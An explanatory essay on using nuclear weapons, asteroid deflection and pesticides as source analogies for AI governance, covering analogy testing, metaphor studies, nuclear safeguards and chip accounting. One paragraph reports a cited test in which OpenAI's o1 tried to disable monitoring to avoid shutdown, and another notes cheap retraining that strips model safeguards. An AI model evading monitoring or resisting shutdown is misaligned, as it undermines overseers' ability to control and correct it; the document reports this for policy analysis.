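# Nuclear weapons, asteroid deflection and pesticides as models for governing advanced AI

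## What is being compared, and why

Governments have decades of practice in writing rules for technologies that can do great good and great harm. People now writing rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow from that practice by proposing international inspections, like those that check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, or official approval before sale, as for medicines. Nuclear technology, asteroid deflection and pesticides are possible source cases, meaning older technologies from which people take lessons for a newer one.

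The main reason to borrow from other fields is that direct evidence about advanced AI is scarce. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of how the state of California should govern the most capable AI systems, takes the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific assessment. Rules made early rest on thin evidence and may turn out useless or unnecessary, but if regulators wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in what the systems can do may come first, leaving it too late to limit the damage. Precautionary design, which means building limits and safety margins into a technology before anyone has observed harm, therefore has to be justified in other ways, partly by history and partly by theory and modelling. Physicists, for example, could predict what a nuclear weapon would do to a city without watching it happen.

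### Two senses of "dual-use"

All these technologies are called "dual-use", which can mean that they have both peaceful and military uses or, more broadly, that they have both beneficial and harmful uses of any kind. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how people might use AI to cause harm, gives both definitions.

A dual-use technology, in the wide sense, is one whose knowledge, materials or products can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. The narrow sense covers only technologies with both civilian and military uses. It suits export controls and arms treaties, where officials want to know whether a shipment of equipment will end up in a power station or a bomb programme, but it leaves out harm that involves no army, such as fraud using an AI-cloned voice or poisoning with rat bait. The wide sense is more useful for this comparison because only it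 covers nuclear technology, asteroid deflection, pesticides and AI together.

The wide sense of "dual-use" is broad enough to include kitchen knives, so knowing that two technologies are both dual-use helps very little in judging whether a rule for one will work for the other. Any argument from one to the other has to rest on more specific features, such as how scarce the ingredients are or how easily an inspector can see them.

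### AI models, compute and agents

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from learned numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions written by a programmer. During training, the developer feeds the model very large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who obtains the file containing the finished weights can copy it and, with suitable hardware, run the model.

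Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. According to the scientific assessment that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* summarises, the compute behind leading models has grown about fourfold a year and the amount of training data about two and a half times a year. At fourfold a year, compute grows 64-fold in three years. Developers have also begun to use more compute after training, while the model works on a question, so the size of a training run is now a weaker guide to what the resulting system can do.

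Regulators are still drawn to compute because it is a number they can ask developers for. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed national databases in *AI Model Registries*, where developers would record a model's size, training compute, security arrangements and test results before releasing it. They took the idea from existing registers of medicines, industrial chemicals and products that contain nuclear material.

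An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person choosing each step. Descriptions of what agents can do go out of date quickly. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* used as its example OpenAI's Operator, which could book a table or order groceries with little supervision. The report listed programming projects of several days among the tasks that models could not generally do alone.

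### The three source cases

Splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei releases energy, which can generate electricity in a reactor or cause an explosion that destroys a city. Reactors and bombs both depend on fissile material, the kinds of uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. This material does not occur naturally in a form ready for a weapon, and producing it takes large, specialised plants. Nuclear technology is a candidate model for governing AI because it could cause enormous harm but depends on a scarce physical ingredient that governments can count, guard and inspect. If advanced AI has a similar ingredient, the most obvious candidate is the specialised chips that supply compute.

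Asteroid deflection is a protective technology. A spacecraft that strikes an asteroid years before a predicted collision changes the asteroid's speed only slightly, but over those years its position shifts enough for it to miss the Earth. A technology that can push asteroids away from the Earth might also be able to push them towards it, a problem known as the deflection dilemma.

A space mission could create a new impact risk by accident. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (2021) considers this risk for Apophis, an asteroid that will pass about 38,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre in 2029. Near the Earth there are small regions of space, called keyholes, where the planet's gravity would bend a passing asteroid onto a course for a later impact. Apophis has many of them, so a research mission that accidentally struck the asteroid could push it towards one. The paper therefore considers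 how far space agencies should hold back from visiting Apophis before the 2029 approach. Protective uses of AI can carry a similar risk. A system that finds software flaws so that engineers can repair them also finds the flaws that an attacker needs.

Pesticides are poisons that people spread deliberately, often over food. This is tolerable because of selective toxicity, which means that a pesticide harms its target species much more than others. Chemists look for compounds that disrupt a process that insects or weeds depend on and that people either lack or can protect by breaking the compound down. Selectivity is never complete. Insect and human nervous systems work in partly similar ways, and German insecticide research produced the first nerve agents in the 1930s.

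A pesticide is a widely used commercial product whose maker tries to build safety into the substance itself. AI developers similarly try to make a model that will help a biologist design a vaccine but will not help anyone design a pathogen. Of the three cases, pesticides seem most like the ordinary business of selling AI, where millions of customers have legitimate uses for the product and a ban would cause large losses.

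### Who draws the comparisons

The best-known comparison is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. It places preventing human extinction by AI among the world's priorities, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories that day. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the field's most eminent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No leader from Meta had signed. In the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center's director Dan Hendrycks called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before anyone built the atomic bomb.

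The statement compares the sizes of risks and doesn't mention any institution or rule. At a United States Senate hearing the same month, senators and witnesses cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI agency, Reason reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "a great analogy". That commission oversees civilian reactors and radioactive materials and has no role in preventing nuclear war, so accepting the Center's statement is no particular reason to accept Altman's analogy, or the reverse.

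*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz calls this literature "small but growing", though it is larger than the literature that draws lessons for AI from asteroid deflection or pesticides.

Writers who compare AI to nuclear weapons disagree about which aspect of the comparison matters. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) finds the likeness in the consequences, which may be irreversible and global. The physical basis differs, since fission needs rare materials and complex plants, while AI models spread cheaply once someone has released the weights. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, rejects the comparison with a sudden nuclear attack. It prefers nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain chain of effects on climate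 and food that might follow a nuclear war, arguing that AI already disrupts societies through disinformation and polarisation. People who fear one sudden catastrophe will want to control whatever makes it possible, while those who fear a spreading disruption will care more about monitoring and about how well institutions absorb shocks.

Asteroids appear far less often. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a 2022 chapter by Baum, de Neufville, Barrett and Ackerman, compares AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Policymakers came to take asteroid risk seriously despite its high "giggle factor", which suggests that a strange-sounding danger can still gain political attention. The summary also draws a caution from all four cases, that extreme severity may not be enough to make anyone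 act. Neither point is about the deflection dilemma, so using that dilemma as a model for AI has to be justified by argument.

Writers offer pesticide rules as a model for AI, though briefly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* has long case studies of the internet, tobacco and the energy industry, and three short examples of regulation that worked: pesticides, building codes and seat belts. It includes American pesticide law because regulators study a product's toxicity, reassess it as knowledge improves, and still allow exemptions when a crop is in danger. The report also notes that the comparison is limited, because a government can confine a pesticide to a territory while computing crosses borders.

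*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI systems that companies run internally before public release, makes a narrower comparison. American manufacturers must get a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency before testing an unregistered pesticide, and the paper cites this as a precedent for official oversight of AI at that early stage. The most direct treatment is a blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), which imagines companies registering systems such as facial recognition with standard test data and sharing the cost of the tests, as chemical manufacturers do. Its author presents this as a thought experiment, not a detailed proposal.

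Related products have also served as models for AI regulation. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, uses the regulation of agricultural products as a precedent. Its example is lead in food, where each meal contains too little for anyone to notice but the damage builds up across a population. *Certified Safe* (2024), a design for the official approval of leading AI models, starts from the FDA's procedure for new drugs. Anyone who recommends pesticide law as a model for AI therefore has to explain what it offers that drug law does not. One answer may be that a drug is supposed to help the person who takes it, while a pesticide is meant to be poisonous, so its regulator has to consider harm to bystanders.

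*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* compares AI with other dual-use technologies, including chemicals that could be used in chemical weapons or explosives, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology. Pesticides are relevant both because regulators approve them as products and because they are related to substances banned by treaty.

### Tools and agents

The three older technologies do nothing until someone uses them, and the rules for them reflect this. They specify who may hold nuclear material, who may launch a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid, and who may spray pesticides and at what dose.

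Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that the risk of AI is "essentially like the risk of any powerful technology". In support, Eden cited the treaties on nuclear material and the novelist Isaac Asimov's remark that safeguards apply to every tool people use. Yet Eden also listed whether anyone can control AI as an open question, which it is not for a simple tool such as a hammer. Eden reported that research had largely found it difficult, if not impossible, to control agents more intelligent than their makers.

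The term "dual-use" also fits poorly when the danger comes from the model itself, since both senses of the term assume a user who has a good or bad end in mind. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes an early-warning system for developers to report dangerous abilities to the government, nonetheless counts autonomy and deception by the model among "dual-use capabilities". It acknowledges that these fall less clearly under existing agencies than biological or cyber risks do.

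Makrehchi treats AI agents that may plan, act and coordinate in open environments as a separate concern. Some experimental evidence supports this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a test in which testers led OpenAI's o1 model to believe that it was being monitored and that acting on its goal would get it shut down. In 5% of cases, the model tried to disable the monitoring. The report says such cases probably pose no immediate risk but point to possible difficulty in keeping AI under human control. Rules for uranium, asteroids and pesticides work by governing what people do with them, so it is unclear how much of that approach still works when the technology takes steps that no user chose.

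## How to test a technology comparison before relying on it

Differences between AI and an older technology are easy to find. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and conclude that the differences matter more. They may be right, but counting can't show it. One difference they list, that AI can resemble human intelligence, hardly affects whether an inspector could count AI chips. Another, that developers often release AI models openly, matters a great deal, because an inspector who finds every chip will still miss a model that people have already downloaded.

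It makes more sense to test a comparison against one particular rule. The test then depends on enabling conditions, the facts about the source case without which its rule would not have worked.

### Earlier work on analogy

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the basic vocabulary in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). The features that two things are known to share are the positive analogy, those known to differ are the negative analogy, and those nobody has checked yet are the neutral analogy. When physicists pictured gas molecules as billiard balls, the positive analogy included moving and colliding, but colour belonged to the negative analogy because molecules have none. Physicists did not yet know whether molecules shared the balls' other properties, which made the picture useful for research. Much of what people would like to know about advanced AI still belongs to the neutral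 analogy.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in 1983 that good analogies carry over relations, especially connected chains of cause and effect, and ignore surface features. An atom resembles the solar system because a heavy centre attracts lighter bodies that circle it, and the sun's heat is irrelevant. By this standard, if AI depends on a scarce ingredient as nuclear weapons do, that is a better reason to borrow nuclear rules than the danger both pose, because whoever controls the ingredient controls production.

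Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught history to American officials, advised in *Thinking in Time* (1986) that decision-makers write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, then list how it resembles and differs from the past case. Yuen Foong Khong showed in *Analogies at War* (1992) that American leaders deciding whether to fight in Vietnam skipped this kind of check. They chose comparisons for their surface likeness and kept them despite contrary evidence. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation describes the 1965 debate as a dispute over whether Vietnam was more like Munich or more like Korea. Both comparisons favoured sending troops, so choosing between them did not test that decision. The French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a reason not to send them, but the officials who raised it lost the argument.

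### The seven steps

The following procedure combines these ideas. A lock for nuclear weapons serves as the example throughout.

1. State the governance question, so that it names someone who has to decide something. "Is AI like the bomb?" is too vague. "Should the United States share AI safety methods with China?" will do.

2. Say what the comparison is for. It might supply a rule to copy, or only a useful term or a warning. In this example the purpose is to find a rule.

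3. Name the rule and its enabling conditions. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are locks that stop anyone without the code from using a weapon. The rule is to give a rival any safety device that you would want it to use. It worked only if the lock added nothing to the weapon's power and if American engineers could explain it without giving away the weapon's design.

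4. Check each condition for AI. Some safety methods probably do add power, since training that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army. Keeping secrets while sharing is also hard. Hatz describes a 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation by Ding, in which complex technologies demanded close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

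5. Look for a difference that reverses the lesson. Most differences only weaken a rule, but a few make it harmful to follow. If a shared safety method makes the rival's models more capable, sharing it could speed up the competition that it was supposed to make safer.

6. Try a second source case, preferably one that suggests a different rule. Klyman and Piliero propose the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres and gave notice of them. No technology changes hands under such an agreement, so the problem in step 5 doesn't arise.

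7. Give a verdict (the rule transfers, transfers with a change, or fails) and say what observation would change it. Here the rule transfers with a change: share only what adds no capability, such as procedures for reporting accidents. If engineers learned to separate a method's safety benefit from its effect on capability, the United States could share more.

Step 3 depends on getting the history right. Klyman and Piliero think that non-proliferation was easier for nuclear technology because hard lines separate its peaceful and military uses, while the same AI system can help to design a drug or a neurotoxin. Röhrlich, a historian of the nuclear age, disputes this history in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She argues that most proliferation crises were disagreements about where the line lay, and that states settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. If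 she is right, states might still be able to negotiate a line for AI, even though none exists today. But nuclear negotiators had measurable things to argue about, such as how far a plant enriched its uranium, and AI negotiators would need to find an equivalent.

### Which uses survive the objection that AI is different

Critics of nuclear comparisons usually have in mind someone who wants to copy a nuclear institution. Hatz found that writers use the comparison in other ways too. The review searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that drew on the nuclear domain to advise on AI, and then followed up their reference lists. The 43 works that qualified deal with four problems:

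- how scientists and governments handle a transformative technology in its early years
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation, the newest group and a fairly optimistic one

Hatz left out works that made no recommendation for AI or said too little about a nuclear case. That is reasonable in a review of lessons, but it made writers who think the comparison is worthless less likely to be counted.

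According to Hatz, the comparison also supplies vocabulary, warnings and a wider range of options, all of which require less similarity between the technologies than copying a rule does. The vocabulary includes concepts such as deterrence, and Hendrycks and colleagues adapted "mutual assured destruction" into a theory in which rival powers hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. One warning comes from Ord's study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that an AI developer shouldn't postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve its lead. The comparison widens the range of options because serious people in the 1940s proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear activities, which makes equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss.

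Critics object to such comparisons partly because AI is new. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), a blog post by a computer scientist, calls modern AI "a fundamentally new concept" and warns that comparisons can mislead general readers. Klyman and Piliero give more specific reasons. In 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, so governments have no monopoly to defend. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply remove its safeguards by further training.

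These objections are decisive against a proposal to copy a rule if the difference removes a condition the rule needs to work. Proposals to create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, face this risk. The objections matter much less when only vocabulary is borrowed, although a term can bring a false assumption with it. Most of the scholars in Hatz's review reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. The objections have almost no force when a precedent is used to widen the range of options, since it then shows only that people once took an idea seriously, not that the idea would work.

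Hatz is too lenient about warnings. When a nuclear policy succeeded because of something that AI lacks, the lesson is that difference, as the review says. But a warning drawn from a failure depends on a similarity. Ord's conclusion holds only if secrets leak from AI companies roughly as they leaked from the Manhattan Project. That claim needs the same checking that a rule does, and the critics could refute it by showing that AI companies keep secrets better.

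Comparisons can also help a government set priorities. RAND, an American research organisation, assessed AI alongside asteroid impacts, nuclear war and other hazards in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). An official deciding how to divide money between these dangers needs some such comparison. However, like the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, it does not support any particular rule.

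### Whether metaphors change policy preferences

If a comparison can steer people towards a policy without their noticing, that is another reason to state the question first. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas, describes five stages at which metaphors shape a technology and the response to it. According to *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025), Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five categories by the aspect of AI they emphasise. Different labels can suggest different responses. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives Maas's examples of a "critical strategic asset" and a "generally enabling technology", neither of which is strictly wrong.

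The best-known experiments on metaphor are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city and asked what the city should do. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. Of the students who read the beast version, 74% proposed policing and punishment, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. The 18-point gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 (calculated from the published counts), which is small by the usual standards of psychology. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence.

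The gap was almost as large (71% against 54%) in a second experiment with 253 people, where the two versions differed by a single word. In another experiment, participants chose which issue to investigate before giving advice, and 40% of those who read the beast version chose the police or prisons, against 22% of those who read the virus version. The effect disappeared when the researchers moved the metaphor to the end of the paragraph participants read. An analyst who starts from nuclear weapons could be influenced in the same way and read only about inspections.

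Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". They found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments, one with 253 Dutch participants and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. In the largest, participants' preference for enforcement, on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged 1.05 after the beast version, 1.09 after the virus version and 1.10 after the neutral one. That experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect. In the two experiments that also measured opinions beforehand, reading any version made people favour enforcement more. These results may not be directly comparable with those from 2011, because Steen and colleagues asked people to rank five listed measures, whereas the 2011 students wrote their own proposals.

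Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, reported that public opinion on crime had shifted but that the metaphors still had an influence. According to Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky also found the effect in the data of Steen and colleagues after changing how they classified the answers. Christmann and Göhring went back to the open question with 115 German speakers and called the result a successful replication. It is a weak one, because the effect reached significance only in a one-sided test that dropped the 26% of participants whose proposals fell equally into both categories. Under the original rule for counting such answers, it was not significant.

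Together, the experiments support at most a small effect of metaphor, which depends on how researchers ask the question and sort the answers. They give little reason to believe that choosing the metaphor determines the policy. None of them was about AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over 12 months and found 20 dominant ones, including "tool" and "thief". But people chose these metaphors themselves, so thinking of AI as a thief may be a cause of their distrust or a result of it.

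### A worked case: fire codes

In *Which Future?*, a talk on the risks of superintelligent AI, Nielsen (2026) compares AI safety with fire safety. He argues that people control fire through building materials, alarms, inspections and fire codes, not by "putting guardrails on matches". One case he applies the comparison to, AI models that could design viruses, is specific enough to test.

The question is whether governments should protect people from such viruses mainly through safeguards in the models or mainly through protections in people's surroundings, such as cleaner indoor air. The comparison is meant to supply the rule that governments should secure the surroundings because safeguards at the source will fail.

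Nielsen supports his point by saying that the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. His source, *Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues, 2017), puts the total cost of fires in buildings that year at $328.5 billion, but $55.4 billion of that was losses, such as deaths and destroyed property. Spending was $273.1 billion, including $46.9 billion for the estimated value of volunteer firefighters' time. The correction doesn't weaken Nielsen's point much, since spending was still about five times losses.

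The spending seems to have reduced losses, although the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Zhuang and colleagues report that the ratio of losses to spending fell from 0.93 in 1980 to 0.20 in 2014. Spending more than doubled over that period, so the ratio would have fallen even if the extra money had achieved nothing. The fall in losses is stronger evidence. They nearly halved after adjusting for inflation, from $105.0 billion to $55.4 billion, but other changes, such as a decline in smoking, probably helped.

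The fire rule depends on at least three conditions. Sources of ignition are too common for anyone to control them all. Fire doesn't adapt, so a wall that resists it today will resist it next year. And governments can make builders pay for protection that also benefits the neighbours.

Control at the source looks hopeless for AI models whose weights are public. Nielsen cites Evo 2, a biological model whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data but acknowledged that further training might undo this. He also cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars retraining a public language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. But a company that keeps its weights on its own servers can, unlike a match manufacturer, watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

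Unlike a fire, an attacker can study the defences. How much this matters depends on the defence. A vaccine against known viruses might fail against a new one, while a filter that traps airborne particles would probably still work. The payment condition holds within a country, because a government can require ventilation in its building code, much as it requires fire doors.

Time is the difference that comes closest to reversing the lesson. Fire losses took 34 years to halve, and Nielsen himself says that society's defences develop only as fast as institutions do, while AI may speed up the discovery of threats. Until those defences are ready, even imperfect safeguards in the models are worth having. Fire safety also addresses the sources of fire. Safety matches light only on a prepared surface, and American rules require child-resistant lighters.

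Aviation, which Nielsen also discusses, is a good second technology to compare with AI because its safety lies largely in the product. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years, which Nielsen explains by saying that crashes hurt airlines and manufacturers badly and immediately. The harm from a virus engineered with an AI's help would fall mostly on people who had never dealt with the AI developer, so the market alone is unlikely to produce the same result.

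Nielsen's rule applies to AI with one change. Governments should secure the surroundings, but keep safeguards on the models while they do it. If safeguards on public weights began to survive cheap retraining, governments should put a larger share of their effort into control at the source. If models as good as the best private ones became free to download within weeks, safeguards would give governments almost no extra time, and Nielsen's original rule would be right. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the leaders were already free to download.

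## Controlling scarce inputs, from fissile material to AI chips

Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling fissile material. Some writers propose controlling advanced chips in the same way, so that nobody can train a dangerous AI model in secret. This would mean tracking chips closely enough to notice when someone diverts enough of them to train such a model. Hatz finds this idea in several security strategies for AI. One is "Chips for Peace", in which member states regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and withhold chips from states that stay outside.

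### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives two reasons why nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium. Getting either in a usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Both are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

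The uranium and plutonium used in weapons come from equipment that also serves power stations. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to a few per cent for reactor fuel, and the same machines, rearranged, can raise it far enough for a weapon. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. A state with a full civilian nuclear industry therefore has most of what it needs to produce weapon material.

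The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. IAEA inspectors try not to miss amounts this large. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

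Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that a significant quantity is not the minimum a bomb needs, although people often assume it is, and points out that the United States Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA also adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, so the choice of number depends on money and politics as well as physics. Baker cites some critics who think the official amounts are two to eight times too high, but the uranium figures have not changed since 1980.

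### How safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Each state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it.

The operator of each facility then keeps accounts of its material. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg, it should have 510 kg left. If the operator measures only 507 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. In a plant that processes powders and liquids, a gap like this may be a measurement error, so someone could hide the removal of material by taking a little at a time.

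Inspectors visit to check the accounts by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. They measure many containers roughly to detect the theft of a large amount from a few, and measure a random selection precisely to detect the theft of a little from each. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched stored material, and therefore whether inspectors can still rely on the last count.

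How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components. The IAEA estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Baker says inspections are usually one, three or 12 months apart, depending on the material. Even monthly visits would leave time to make components from plutonium metal, so the IAEA also relies on cameras, seals and visits at random times.

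Environmental sampling can reveal nuclear work that a state has not declared. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material. The IAEA used this method to find man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. When a state can't explain such a finding, the IAEA can report it to the United Nations Security Council, but the NPT sets no penalty.

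### One breach detected, one programme missed

North Korea admitted inspectors in 1992, and they found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The safeguards thus gave governments 14 years' warning before North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. But detection alone could not make North Korea stop, and governments failed to prevent the test even though they spent much of that time negotiating.

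During the 1980s, Iraq worked towards a bomb at secret facilities while inspectors checked the ones it had declared. The IAEA uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, treat Iraq as the one exception to an extraordinarily successful record, but in Baker's history, Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same type of agreement without the IAEA noticing.

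Baker knows of no state that has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these comprehensive safeguards. Either the accounting deterred cheating or states found it easier to cheat elsewhere. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice. Baker found no known case of a state building a secret fuel plant under the protocol. That is encouraging, but few states have tested the protocol, and inspectors still depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

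### The same steps for AI chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than AI's other ingredients, such as data and algorithms. Large data centres are detectable because they use thousands of chips and a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, which can't be copied the way algorithms can. Regulators can also measure compute, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

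Advanced chips have more concentrated suppliers than nuclear equipment, which makes them easier to control in this respect. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between six and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) names two such companies: TSMC in Taiwan, which dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which supplies the machines TSMC relies on.

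Sastry and colleagues point out in a footnote that a chip corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium. A centrifuge produces enriched uranium, which an inspector can weigh, while a chip processes data to produce model weights, which the owner can copy or send abroad over the internet. Chip accounting therefore covers only the machines, while nuclear accounting also covers what they produce.

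Baker works out in detail how inspectors could account for chips, mostly by adapting nuclear methods. The table compares the two systems.

| Nuclear safeguards | Equivalent for AI chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| States declare material and facilities | States declare advanced chips, chip-making machines and data centres | Private companies own most of the chips |
| Operators balance what arrives against what leaves | Owners report where each chip is, using a unique identifier | A cheat could forge identifiers |
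| Seals and cameras preserve a count between visits | Cameras watch chips in storage and in transit | Data centres often move and replace chips |
| Inspectors measure a random sample | Inspectors pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips | Owners fear theft of secrets |
| Swabs reveal undeclared work | None | Chips leave no telltale particles |
| Intelligence agencies search for secret sites | Agencies use satellites and purchase records | Ordinary data centres look similar |

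Some nuclear monitoring methods suit chips badly because chips are so small. American and Soviet monitors once lived beside each other's missile factories and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Baker suggests similar monitoring at chip factories, but someone could carry a chip out in a pocket. He also suggests putting sensors on the chip-making machines, which would probably be more useful because the sensors could count chips as the factory made them.

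Even with a perfect count, inspectors would know only where the chips are. To learn whether a declared data centre had trained a forbidden model, they would need a record of what its chips did. Baker relies on a proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with the developer's account of its training. Engineers would still have to make this secure and affordable without exposing the developer's secrets.

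Baker is cautiously optimistic. He estimates that inspecting chips would cost about as much as states accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. (The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.) He also argues that, with enough preparation, each foreseeable obstacle would be no worse than one that nuclear negotiators overcame. But problems that are manageable individually can still prevent an agreement when combined. Fear of nuclear war also motivated nuclear negotiators, and Baker concedes that governments would currently tolerate less for AI security.

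### Compute thresholds in law

Two laws already use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

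Both laws allow training above their thresholds but require paperwork and tests, whereas a missing significant quantity of plutonium would be an international emergency. The AI thresholds can therefore be crude, as long as they continue to cover the models the laws are meant to regulate.

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) on chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over the 90 days, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same capability threefold each year, then two years later the developer needs a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and about 3,600 chips. That run falls below California's threshold and barely exceeds the European one.

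The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year.

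| Compute needed for the same capability | Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9,800 |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4,000 |
| Falls threefold a year | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| Falls fourfold a year | 4-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2,000 |
| Halves every 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

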